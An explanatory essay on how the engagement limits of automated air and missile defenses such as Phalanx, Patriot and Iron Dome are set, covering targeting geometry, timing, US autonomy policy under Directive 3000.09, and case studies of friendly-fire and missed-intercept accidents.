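# How the engagement limits of automated air and missile defenses are set, and how well they hold

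## How an automated air defense engagement works and where its limits sit

An automated air and missile defense uses radar and computers to find an incoming weapon and work out where it is going, and guns or missiles to shoot at it. In some modes it does this without a human decision for each shot. Navies use such defenses to protect ships, and armies use them to protect bases, cities and troops. People decide in advance where an object must be, how it must move and what it must resemble before the defense may fire on it. Each of these conditions is a limit, and together they make up the defense's engagement envelope.

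Phalanx is a six-barreled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars, which warships carry as a last defense against missiles. Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers and of several allied navies, connects a large radar to long-range missiles through a common set of computers. Patriot is a US Army missile battery, also used by many allies, that engages aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. It has a ground radar, a control van for a small crew and several launchers. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets but does not fire at those its computer predicts will land on open ground. Military camps have their own rocket defenses, which the US Army calls C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). One of these is a Phalanx gun on a trailer, with shells that self-destruct in the air so that they do not fall on the surrounding area.

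Automation in air defense long predates the current argument about AI weapons, and is older even than the digital computer. In 1944 British and American crews shot down V-1 flying bombs with guns aimed by a tracking radar and an analog computer. By the early 1960s the US Navy had shipboard computers that stored a picture of the surrounding airspace and proposed which weapon should engage which target. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made Styx missiles in October 1967, navies began to look for a defense that could react faster than a crew passing reports by voice. Phalanx entered US service in 1980 and Aegis in 1983, followed soon after by Patriot. The trailer-mounted guns went to Iraq in 2005, and Iron Dome began work in 2011. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the Pentagon had been integrating autonomous weapons "for decades" and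 gave Aegis and Phalanx as examples, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an anti-ship missile approaches a warship at 280 m/s, 3 m above the waves. The ship's radar is 15 m above the sea.

The radar first picks up an echo. Limits can apply at this stage, because operators can set the radar to ignore certain bearings or drop echoes below a chosen speed. Waves and birds also produce echoes, so the computer opens a track only after several echoes form a consistent line. A track is the computer's running record of one detected object, including its position, speed and assigned identity. Every later test uses the track, so an error in its height or speed may lead to a wrong result even if the later steps work correctly. A system may therefore require a minimum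 track quality, such as a certain number of consistent updates, before it goes further.

The computer then classifies the track, or works out what kind of object it is, by comparing its speed, height, path and any radar emissions with a threat library, the stored descriptions of hostile weapons. Identification is a separate step that determines whose object it is. The main tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Crews can also check Link 16, the data network on which US and allied ships, aircraft and batteries share positions and tracks. The missile gives no IFF reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft when classification and identification both failed.

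The computer then judges the threat by projecting each track forward to find how close it will pass to the ship and how soon. Much of the filtering by limits on position and motion happens at this step. For instance, a track that will pass 8 km astern is probably no danger to the ship, however fast it is. The computer ranks the remaining tracks by urgency and looks for a weapon that can reach each one in time. It also has to exclude directions in which the gun may not fire, for instance because the ship's mast is in the way.

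The question of whether to fire arises only at this stage, and the answer also depends on limits unrelated to the target: whether the weapon is in an automatic mode, whether someone has turned the key, whether the rules of engagement (the orders stating when force may be used) currently allow a shot, and whether higher command has told its units to hold fire. On an Aegis ship, the captain approves if-then rules that determine how the computer treats tracks of a given description. In an automatic engagement, the system fires on a track that meets preset conditions without further human approval, though a person may still be able to stop it.

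Finally, the radar checks whether the track has broken up, slowed or turned away. If it has not, the computer goes back to choosing a weapon, now with less time. A damaged missile that keeps coming can meet every condition again and trigger a second burst. Crews will usually want this, because wreckage traveling at 280 m/s can still ruin a ship's radar.

Where a limit sits in this sequence affects what the crew can see. When a limit applies near the end, the track still appears on the display, and someone can question it. The crew never sees an echo that the radar discards at the start, so a badly chosen filter may go unnoticed until it causes the system to miss a real threat.

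### Reach and envelope

A weapon's reach is the area in which it can physically hit a target. It depends on the interceptor's fuel, speed, turning ability and minimum range, and on what the radar can follow. The engagement envelope is the area in which the system is allowed to fire automatically. Suppose a ship's missiles reach 30 km, but the captain is in a strait full of airliners and allows automatic engagement only inside 10 km. A track at 20 km is then within reach but outside the envelope. If the captain instead allowed automatic engagement out to 40 km, the system still could not engage a track until it came within 30 km, because a target must be inside both the envelope and the weapon's reach. Manufacturers' published ranges describe reach, so they are a very poor guide to what a given battery will fire on automatically.

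An envelope is easiest to understand as a list. With invented numbers, the ship's might read:

- bearing between 180 and 270 degrees
- distance under 10 km
- height under 100 m
- speed above 200 m/s
- predicted path passing within 500 m of the ship
- no valid friendly reply to IFF
- automatic mode on, and no order to hold fire

A track must satisfy all seven lines at once to be eligible. In set notation, the envelope E is the intersection C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ C₇, where each C is the set of situations that satisfy one line. Replacing any C with a larger set that contains it can only leave E the same or enlarge it. Every track that was eligible before remains eligible, and any newly eligible track is one that only the old version of that line had excluded.

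The area covered can grow faster than the change in settings might suggest. A 90-degree sector with a radius of 10 km covers about 79 square kilometers of sea. Doubling the radius increases that to about 314 square kilometers, and doubling the angle to 180 degrees as well increases it to about 628, eight times the original area.

Loosening one limit can make the system rely more on another that nobody changed, which is perhaps a bigger concern than the added area. Suppose a crew worried about slow drones lowers the minimum target speed from 200 m/s to 60 m/s. The ship's own helicopter then returns from the southwest, flying low at 70 m/s. Like any returning helicopter, it meets the conditions on bearing, distance, height and predicted path. Before the change, it was too slow to be engaged, whether or not its transponder worked. Now only its IFF reply keeps the gun from engaging it.

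A tighter envelope can exclude real missiles. One on a bearing of 275 degrees falls outside this envelope, so the crew would have to engage it by hand in the time left.

### The time budget

There is often very little time left, and this is the main reason for automating the shot at all. The Earth curves, so a low missile stays hidden below the horizon until it is close. For a radar at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can detect the target is roughly

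d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The factor 4.12 accounts for the slight downward bending of radar waves in normal air. With the radar at 15 m and the missile at 3 m, the square roots are 3.87 and 1.73, and d is about 23 km. At 280 m/s, the missile covers that distance in a little over 80 seconds.

Most of those seconds are not available for deciding whether to fire. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the captain wants to hit the missile 10 km from the ship and that the interceptor averages 700 m/s. The interceptor needs 14 seconds to fly 10 km, and the missile would then be 36 seconds from the ship. The interceptor must therefore launch about 50 seconds before the missile would hit, which leaves about 32 seconds for everything earlier. If the radar takes 6 of those seconds to build a firm track, people and computers have about 26 seconds to classify, identify, judge and decide.

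An alert crew could probably do that by hand for one missile. With four arriving together, an operator who takes them one at a time has six and a half seconds for each. This is a saturation attack, one with more simultaneous threats than operators can handle one by one. Faster missiles also leave less time. A missile at 800 m/s crosses the same 23 km in 29 seconds, so intercepting it at 10 km would require a launch about two seconds after the first echo, before the radar has a firm track. The ship therefore has to let the missile come closer. Assuming a gun like Phalanx has a range of 1.5 km, even the slower missile is only about five seconds away when it comes within range, which is too little time for useful discussion.

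Doubling the radar's height to 30 m adds under 7 km of warning, or about 24 seconds. The target's altitude matters much more. By the same formula, an airliner at 10,000 m comes over the 15 m radar's horizon more than 400 km away, and at 250 m/s it would need nearly half an hour to arrive. Real radars may not detect it that far out, but the warning would still be much longer. The case for automatic engagement is therefore strong for low, fast or numerous weapons and much weaker for a single high-flying aircraft, which a crew may have minutes to identify. An envelope that includes such aircraft needs a justification other than the 80 seconds.

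### Approving a shot and stopping one

With the same radar and missile, an air defense system can either require a person to approve each shot or fire unless a person stops it. Writers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". The Pentagon's nearest terms are "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised autonomous", as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains.

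When a confused or distracted operator does nothing, a system that needs approval to fire holds its fire, and the likely loss is the ship. A system that the operator can only stop fires anyway, and the likely loss is whoever was in the aircraft. Suppose the computer announces an eligible track and fires four seconds later, but the supervisor needs ten seconds to call up the track and notice that it is climbing away. The supervisor cannot stop that shot in time, and could have influenced it only earlier, when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode and how wide to make the envelope.

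Operator approval is also an imperfect safeguard, because an operator who has six and a half seconds per track and little information beyond the computer's label may approve nearly everything.

Policy, rather than hardware, often determines which arrangement applies. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described the operator as making the final decision on whether to engage. Similarly, the crew of an air defense system with several firing modes can change from one arrangement to the other with a switch.

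### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on. An air defense system in automatic mode meets that definition even when a person is supervising it.

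The general standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to approve every shot. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. One factor is the time available to engage, such as the 80 seconds mentioned earlier.

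The Department of Defense requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A system that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The department also requires controls that a trained operator can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a system is fielded, officials must watch for changes in it or its surroundings that call for new testing to guard against unintended engagements.

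The clause on time and area gives no figures. It ties the limit to human intentions and lets the people who write the settings choose the numbers. It covers engagements, which last seconds or minutes for these weapons, but does not settle how many days a crew may leave automatic mode running.

Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Most of these air defenses are exempt. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms locally against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may be located away from the installation it protects, as part of a network. Another exemption covers the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

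Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no autonomous mode. A battery with an automatic mode cannot use this exemption, even if its crew approves every shot by hand, and has to qualify as local defense instead. Pentagon acquisition guidance must require a written record of any decision that a system is exempt, ideally once before development and once before fielding.

An article in War on the Rocks defends the exemption for bases and ships, arguing that such systems have existed for decades and that existing reviews are enough to ensure their safety. That argument is reasonable for a mature gun in a familiar role, but less convincing for the settings, which can change in an afternoon without any new weapon to review. The requirements on testing, controls, time and area still apply to exempt systems, so in practice the exemption leaves judgment about a particular air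 defense to the ordinary acquisition process and the chain of command. Outsiders can see little of how that works. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

The 2023 edition was not revised through 2025, and in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still dated the last update to 2023. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new edition. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on September 3, and called for annual reviews after that. The new edition was meant to keep pace with AI and respect the chain of command, as part of a broader policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum did not itself change the clause on time and area or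 the exemption for local defense.

In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to US troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, meaning attacks on one's own or allied forces. He also warned that such an incident could lead to the United States losing access to foreign bases and airspace. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. Any edition dated after January 25, 2023 would replace the requirements described here, including the exemption under which most of these defenses operate.

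## Limits on place, height, speed and predicted path

The people who write a system's settings choose the numbers for time and area, which Directive 3000.09 does not specify. Most of these numbers apply to an object's position, height, speed and predicted path. A radar can measure these without any reply from the object, so the limits still work when a crew knows nothing else about a track. Their weakness is that very different objects can move similarly.

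### Sectors, height, range and speed

A sector limit consists of two bearings. The computer checks whether the track's bearing differs from that of the sector's middle by less than half the sector's width. It passes tracks inside a permitted sector to the next test and stops testing those inside a forbidden sector.

Each forbidden sector has to be measured from the right reference direction. A ship's mast blocks the gun at the same angle from the bow on any course, so the sector around it has to turn with the ship, while a sector over an airfield ashore has to stay fixed relative to north. If a crew enters the airfield's sector as 40 to 60 degrees off the bow and the ship then turns 30 degrees to the right, the sector turns with the ship and no longer covers the airfield. Even a sector fixed to north needs regular updates, because the airfield's bearing changes as the ship sails past.

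Range and height bands set a minimum and a maximum. Radar measures distance very well, but it derives height from the angle of the returning echo, so height errors grow with distance. An angle error of 0.2 degrees causes a height error of about 10 m at 3 km and about 70 m at 20 km. At 20 km, a helicopter flying at 150 m could therefore appear to be below a 100 m ceiling. Reflections from the sea make low angles even harder to measure.

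A minimum speed excludes birds, boats and many helicopters, although crews may lower it when they expect slow drones. A maximum speed excludes false tracks and objects too fast for the weapon to hit. The Doppler shift of an echo shows only how fast an object is moving directly toward or away from the radar. A missile flying at 280 m/s on a course 80 degrees off the line to the ship has a closing speed of only 49 m/s, so it would fail a 200 m/s minimum applied to closing speed. The computer can calculate the missile's full speed from successive positions, but it needs several more radar updates.

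A simple check also tests whether an object is getting closer to the ship. It excludes everything moving away, including the ship's own departing aircraft. The check is weak on its own, because an airliner flying past the ship also gets closer until it passes.

### Closest approach

A better test estimates how near the object will come. The computer splits the object's velocity relative to the ship into a closing speed c, along the line between them, and a sideways speed u, across that line. If the object is now at distance r and holds a straight course, it will pass the ship at a distance of

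d = r × u / √(c² + u²)

and will reach that point after

t = r × c / (c² + u²)

The fraction u / √(c² + u²) is the sine of the angle between the object's course and the direct line to the ship. For a hypothetical object 10 km away, closing at 250 m/s (c) and drifting sideways at 30 m/s (u), the square root is about 251.8. The closest distance d is therefore 10,000 × 30 / 251.8, or about 1,190 m, and the object reaches it in a time t of about 39 seconds. That distance is outside a limit of 1 km but within a limit of 1.5 km.

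If the radar measured the object's sideways speed as 25 m/s instead of 30 m/s, the predicted passing distance would be 995 m, just inside the 1 km limit. The same 5 m/s error changes the prediction by about 200 m at 10 km but only about 40 m at 2 km. A crew that wants to decide early therefore has to accept a less reliable decision or set a wider limit to allow for the error.

The ship's own movement also affects how close the object is predicted to pass. If the ship steams at 15 m/s across the line of approach, the relative sideways speed becomes either 15 or 45 m/s, depending on the ship's direction, and the predicted passing distance becomes about 600 m or 1,770 m. A turn by the ship can therefore bring the object inside the limit even if the object holds its course.

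An airliner flying directly overhead at 10,000 m has a closest approach of zero if the computer measures only horizontal distance. The computer must therefore either calculate the distance in three dimensions or apply a separate height limit.

The formula also assumes a straight course, but missiles can turn. To hit the ship from 10 km, the object in the example would need a steady sideways acceleration of only about 1.5 m/s², or 0.15 times the acceleration of gravity (0.15 g). If it started turning at 3 km, it would need about 1.7 g, and at 1.5 km nearly 7 g. Designers can therefore test whether an object could still turn and hit the ship, instead of where it will pass. This is safer for the ship, but at long range almost anything approaching meets this test, including most passing aircraft, and the test becomes selective only in the last few kilometers.

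### How Phalanx selects targets

Phalanx does not use IFF and relies almost entirely on tests of this kind. Its search radar measures each contact's bearing, distance, speed, heading and height. The computer discards contacts that are moving away and those outside a minimum and maximum speed, which the operator can adjust within fixed bounds. If a contact is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its course and speed whether it could still turn and hit the ship. A second radar with a narrower beam takes over contacts that pass these tests at about 8 km. At about 2 km the system either fires or recommends firing, depending on its mode.

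This design lets the Phalanx gun keep working when the rest of the ship's combat system is damaged. A U.S. Navy fact sheet lists threat evaluation, tracking, firing, kill assessment and ceasefire among the system's functions. Motion is also a good way to distinguish missiles from the background. The naval reference site NavWeaps reports that in 1977 trials aboard USS Bigelow, Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy radar jamming.

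Islands are fairly easy to handle because they do not move, but a friendly jet flying low toward the ship can pass every test that an attacking jet passes. People have to keep the friendly jet safe, either by routing it around the gun's envelope or by taking the gun out of automatic mode before it arrives.

### Three accidents

On October 11, 1989, in an exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia, the cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone. The gun hit the drone and then fired again as the drone fell toward the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

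The falling drone was presumably still approaching El Paso fast enough to count as a threat. The motion tests could not distinguish wreckage from a working missile, and there was good reason to keep shooting at wreckage: in February 1983, debris from a drone that USS Antrim's Phalanx had just destroyed bounced off the sea and hit the ship, killing a civilian instructor. The more serious gap in 1989 was that limits on the target's position do not control where rounds that miss will land. Phalanx has an effective range of about 1.5 km, but its rounds can travel about 5.5 km. A forbidden sector over Iwo Jima could have prevented the second burst from hitting the ship, but someone would have had to keep moving the sector as the two ships changed position.

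Another ship was in the line of fire on February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, when the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the ships were shelling Iraqi-occupied Faylakah Island when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that gives a strong radar echo and draws missiles away. Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit Missouri, one of which went through thin metal and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

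The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst in a separate false alarm later that afternoon, after Gloucester had left. In that account, the crew of the destroyer HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned the other ships of a probable missile launch. Missouri's chaff then fell between the two American ships. The War Zone adds that Jarrett's gun had not fired at the real Silkworm earlier in the day because the missile was out of range.

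The chaff evidently met the range condition, but it is less clear how it met the speed condition. A chaff cloud soon slows to the speed of the wind, so a minimum speed suited to missiles should exclude it. The gun may have detected the chaff just after launch, while it was still moving fast, or the crew may have set a low minimum. The Pentagon wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", which would fit a faulty speed measurement. But if the chaff did meet every limit, the gun worked as designed and the limits were at fault. In either case, the system could not distinguish a reflective cloud from a missile, and it fired with a friendly battleship in the background.

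In the third accident, on June 4, 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft instead of the target the plane was towing for the ship. The accident happened during a multinational exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. Both aviators ejected, and Yugiri rescued them.

Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, puts the aircraft at 700 feet and 340 knots, approaching from the ship's left with the target 5.5 to 6 km behind it. An aircraft and the target it tows have nearly the same course, height and speed, so only their positions can be used to tell them apart. At 340 knots, or 175 m/s, a target 5.5 to 6 km behind would arrive 31 to 34 seconds after the aircraft. The length of the tow is disputed, though. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives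 figures of about 2.5 miles and about 100 m. At 100 m the gap would have been little more than half a second, too short for the crew to use.

The Japanese inquiry found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before contacting the A-6 to confirm its position, and that the captain failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The limit that should have protected the A-6 was thus a step in the crew's procedure. Once the officer had skipped it, the gun had no other way to rule out the aircraft, which was a fast object approaching the ship. A Japanese navy official had at first suspected a mechanical problem, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported the day after the incident.

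### Guns that share the sky with friendly aircraft

The problem is worse for a gun that defends a base, because helicopters and transport aircraft may be overhead all day. The land-based Phalanx fires shells that self-destruct, which protects people under the far end of the trajectory, but aircraft close to the gun's line of fire need a different safeguard.

The geometric solution is a forbidden sector that moves with each friendly aircraft. A control computer receives the aircraft's position, calculates its direction from the gun, and blocks firing while the barrel points too close to that direction. The blocked sector has to extend ahead of the aircraft because the rounds take time to arrive. In an invented example, a helicopter 1,500 m from the gun crosses its front at 60 m/s, and the rounds average 900 m/s. The rounds take about 1.7 seconds to arrive, during which the helicopter moves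 100 m. In a two-second burst, the helicopter moves another 120 m before the last round leaves the barrel. The sector must therefore extend at least 220 m ahead of the helicopter, or about 8 degrees as measured from the gun, plus a margin for scatter and for delay in the position report.

While that block is in place, the gun cannot engage a mortar bomb arriving from the same direction. A busy flight path over the base can open a regular gap in its defense, which gives crews some reason to keep the margins small. The method also fails for any aircraft whose position does not reach the computer. A fixed forbidden sector over the runway approach needs no position reports, but it leaves the approach undefended at all times.

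### Predicting where a rocket will land

For Iron Dome, the test that matters most is where the rocket will hit the ground. An unguided rocket makes this possible because, once its motor burns out, only gravity and the air act on it. If air resistance is left out, a rocket at height h with a climbing speed w will hit level ground after

t = (w + √(w² + 2gh)) / g

where g is 9.81 m/s². Multiplying t by the horizontal speed gives the remaining distance over the ground. Take an invented rocket at 2,000 m, climbing at 100 m/s and moving horizontally at 200 m/s. It will land in about 33 seconds, some 6.6 km further on. A real system must also account for drag, which shortens the flight, and for wind. It cannot predict well while the motor is still burning, and a guided rocket could change course after the prediction.

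The prediction is an area rather than a single point, because every measurement has some error. If the horizontal speed in the example is wrong by 3 percent, the impact point moves by nearly 200 m. The computer compares the predicted area with a map of places to defend and does not engage rockets headed elsewhere. The people who draw the map therefore set a limit on engagement. Adding a 200 m safety margin around a circular town with a radius of 1 km increases the defended area by 44 percent, and the battery will fire interceptors at some rockets that would have landed in fields.

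Not firing at rockets predicted to land in open areas can save many interceptors. CSIS's *IDF Deploys Additional Iron Dome Defenses* (2018) quotes the newspaper Haaretz on a weekend in July 2018 when militants in Gaza fired about 200 rockets and mortar shells. Of these, 73 struck open areas and Iron Dome intercepted 37. In May 2019, Janes, a defense publisher, reported Israeli military figures of 690 launches and 240 interceptions in 48 hours, and a success rate of 86 percent against rockets fired at urban areas. If the 240 interceptions are that 86 percent, about 280 rockets were heading for urban areas and about 410, or 60 percent of the total, were not. Such success rates depend partly on which areas are marked for defense, since leaving out a hard-to-defend village would raise the percentage without stopping any more rockets.

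On the evening of March 25, 2018, Iron Dome fired at machine-gun bullets during a large Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza. Sirens sounded in Sderot and nearby districts within a few minutes. Ynetnews' *Iron Dome interceptor barrage* reported that the army soon announced there had been no rocket barrage and that machine-gun fire had triggered the interceptors. Most reports counted 10 interceptors, though The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* counted 11.

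The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied that the system or its crew had made an error. Ahronheim (2018), in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*, reported the preliminary finding that operators had calibrated the system to a very high sensitivity. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich said it had detected a launch toward Zikim that "acted like a ballistic missile in every way". This is plausible as a description of the motion, because a bullet fired upward also follows a curve under gravity and air resistance, and its predicted impact point can fall inside a defended area. Its much weaker echo, shorter flight and lack of a burning motor should distinguish it from a rocket. A higher sensitivity probably means that the system accepts weaker or briefer signals, and so is less able to tell bullets from rockets before it predicts the impact.

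An IDF official defended the choice by saying that the army "doesn't take any chances" with communities in the south (Guttman, 2018, *IDF official*). The costs explain much of this attitude. Guttman put an interceptor at $100,000 and Ahronheim at $50,000. If a rocket that gets through would do a hypothetical $5 million of damage, then at Guttman's price firing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 2 percent, even before counting lives. A crew following that rule will fire at many things that are not rockets.

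Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions that night in response to the false alarm, according to The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (2018). The article suggested that the army may have thought the exercise was aimed at Israel. A sensitive setting is much harder to justify if people treat each launch as evidence of an attack and shoot back than if it only wastes interceptors.

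### The clock error at Dhahran

A geometric limit can also fail by excluding a real missile. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile struck a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the computer kept time.

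Patriot first searched the whole radar beam. When it found an object with the characteristics of a Scud, it used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate a range gate, the stretch of sky where the object should appear next. It then processed only echoes from inside the gate. If an object appeared there, Patriot treated it as a confirmed Scud and could engage it if it was within firing range. The range gate therefore limited engagement by predicted path, because Patriot could not engage an object that appeared outside the gate, however close the object was to its target.

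The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel calculates in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or roughly one in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the calculated time was 0.3433 seconds behind.

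The timing error alone should not have mattered, because the range gate depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times carry almost the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. Over a ten-second interval, the remaining error would shift a Scud's predicted position by about 2 cm. Skeel found that the problem came from an incomplete software improvement. To help Patriot deal with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate time-conversion routine, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program converted time. The computer then subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, so the prediction included the full error accumulated since startup.

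GAO calculated how the error grew:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph (1,676 m/s), which would make the final shift about 575 m. Patriot lost a target once the gate had shifted by half its size. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after eight hours, which the table lists as 55 m. That implies a gate about 275 m deep, which would lose the target at a shift of about 137 m. By GAO's figures, the gate at Dhahran had shifted about five times that far, so the difference in speed does not affect the conclusion.

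The longest safe running time follows from the same numbers. If s is the largest tolerable shift, v the missile's speed and ε the clock's relative error, then

T = s / (ε × v)

With s at 137 m, v at 2,000 m/s and ε at 2⁻²⁰, T is about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. After that the battery could no longer track a Scud, so T limited engagement just as a sector or minimum speed did. But no one had written this limit down, and the crew had no setting or display for it. T also depends on the target's speed. Against an aircraft at 1,500 mph, the fastest kind of target in the original design, the fault would have taken about 60 hours to have the same effect with a gate of the same size. The designers had expected a battery to run for only a few hours before moving, so even 20 hours would have seemed ample. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place for long periods, and the Scuds they faced flew more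 than twice as fast as those aircraft.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army had enough information to calculate how many hours a Patriot could run before it stopped working. US commanders had decided not to attach external data recorders to their Patriots because they feared causing a shutdown, but Israeli commanders used them. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on February 11. Officials there thought the long running times were unusual. They prepared a correction, which was released on February 16, but did not calculate the time limit. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without giving a number of hours. They assumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software reached it the next day.

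A crew that received the warning could not tell whether it applied after 10 hours or 200, and had an obvious reason to keep the radar on. But restarting the computer took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An instruction to restart every 12 hours would have kept the shift to about 82 m, and the six batteries around Dhahran could probably have taken turns restarting. A restart would have let the battery track the missile and try to intercept it, but might not have saved the barracks. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

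## Threat libraries and the Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot's computer must classify a radar echo as a Scud rather than an airplane before it can predict where the Scud should appear next. It does this by comparing the track with its threat library. A library match is a limit, like a sector or a minimum speed, but it is harder to picture because it reduces many measurements to one label. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, wrong labels led American Patriot batteries to shoot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

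### What an entry holds

An entry lists the values that a radar can measure for one weapon or class of weapons. The basic values are speed, height and angle of descent. An entry may also include the strength of the echo, the flutter that spinning engine blades add to it, and any radar or radio signals the weapon sends out. Patriot's computers calculate altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish planes from missiles and one type of missile from another, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

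The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of a British inquiry, lists the lack of an IFF reply among the characteristics Patriot uses to recognize hostile missiles. This makes sense for anti-radiation missiles, which threaten the air defense itself by homing on radar emissions, because no missile answers an IFF query. But an aircraft whose transponder fails loses its best proof of being friendly and also matches one of the characteristics of a hostile missile.

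The simplest way to compare a track with an entry is to give each feature a permitted range and require the track to fall inside all of them. Another is to add up how far the track lies from the weapon's typical values:

D = Σ ((x − m) / s)²

Here x is the measured value of a feature, m is the typical value for the weapon, and s is the spread that the designers allow. A small D means a close match. For example, an invented entry for a low-flying missile might have a typical speed of 275 m/s (spread 40) and a typical descent angle of 2.5 degrees (spread 2). A jet descending at 12 degrees and 250 m/s scores 0.4 for speed and 22.6 for descent, or 23 in total. If the computer accepts any total under 9 as a match, the jet does not match. If the designers raise the spread for descent to 8 degrees so that one entry can cover several missiles, the jet's total drops to 1.8 and it matches.

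Combining entries can cause trouble even when every entry is accurate. The numbers in this table are also invented:

| Feature | Diving missile | Low-flying missile | Combined range | Jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 500–900 | 200–350 | 200–900 | 250 |
| Height at 25 km (km) | 8–15 | 0.1–3 | 0.1–15 | 5.5 |
| Descent (degrees) | 15–45 | 0–5 | 0–45 | 12 |

The jet is too slow, too low and too shallow to be the diving missile, and too high and too steep to be the low-flying one. It still passes every test in the combined column because that column allows a slow object on a fairly steep path, although neither missile flies that way. Each weapon that designers add to a combined entry can allow more combinations of speed, height and angle that match no listed weapon but may match friendly aircraft.

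Engineers at the Army and at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, presumably write the baseline entries, which reach the batteries in numbered software releases. McCarthy's 2013 MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, explains that the battalion headquarters normally sends each battery its set-up data over a data link, and that a crew can also type in classification criteria by hand. A battery does not know enough about the enemy's weapons to decide what to type. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, argues that Australia's new air defense will need threat data from the army, the air force and the country's whole intelligence community.

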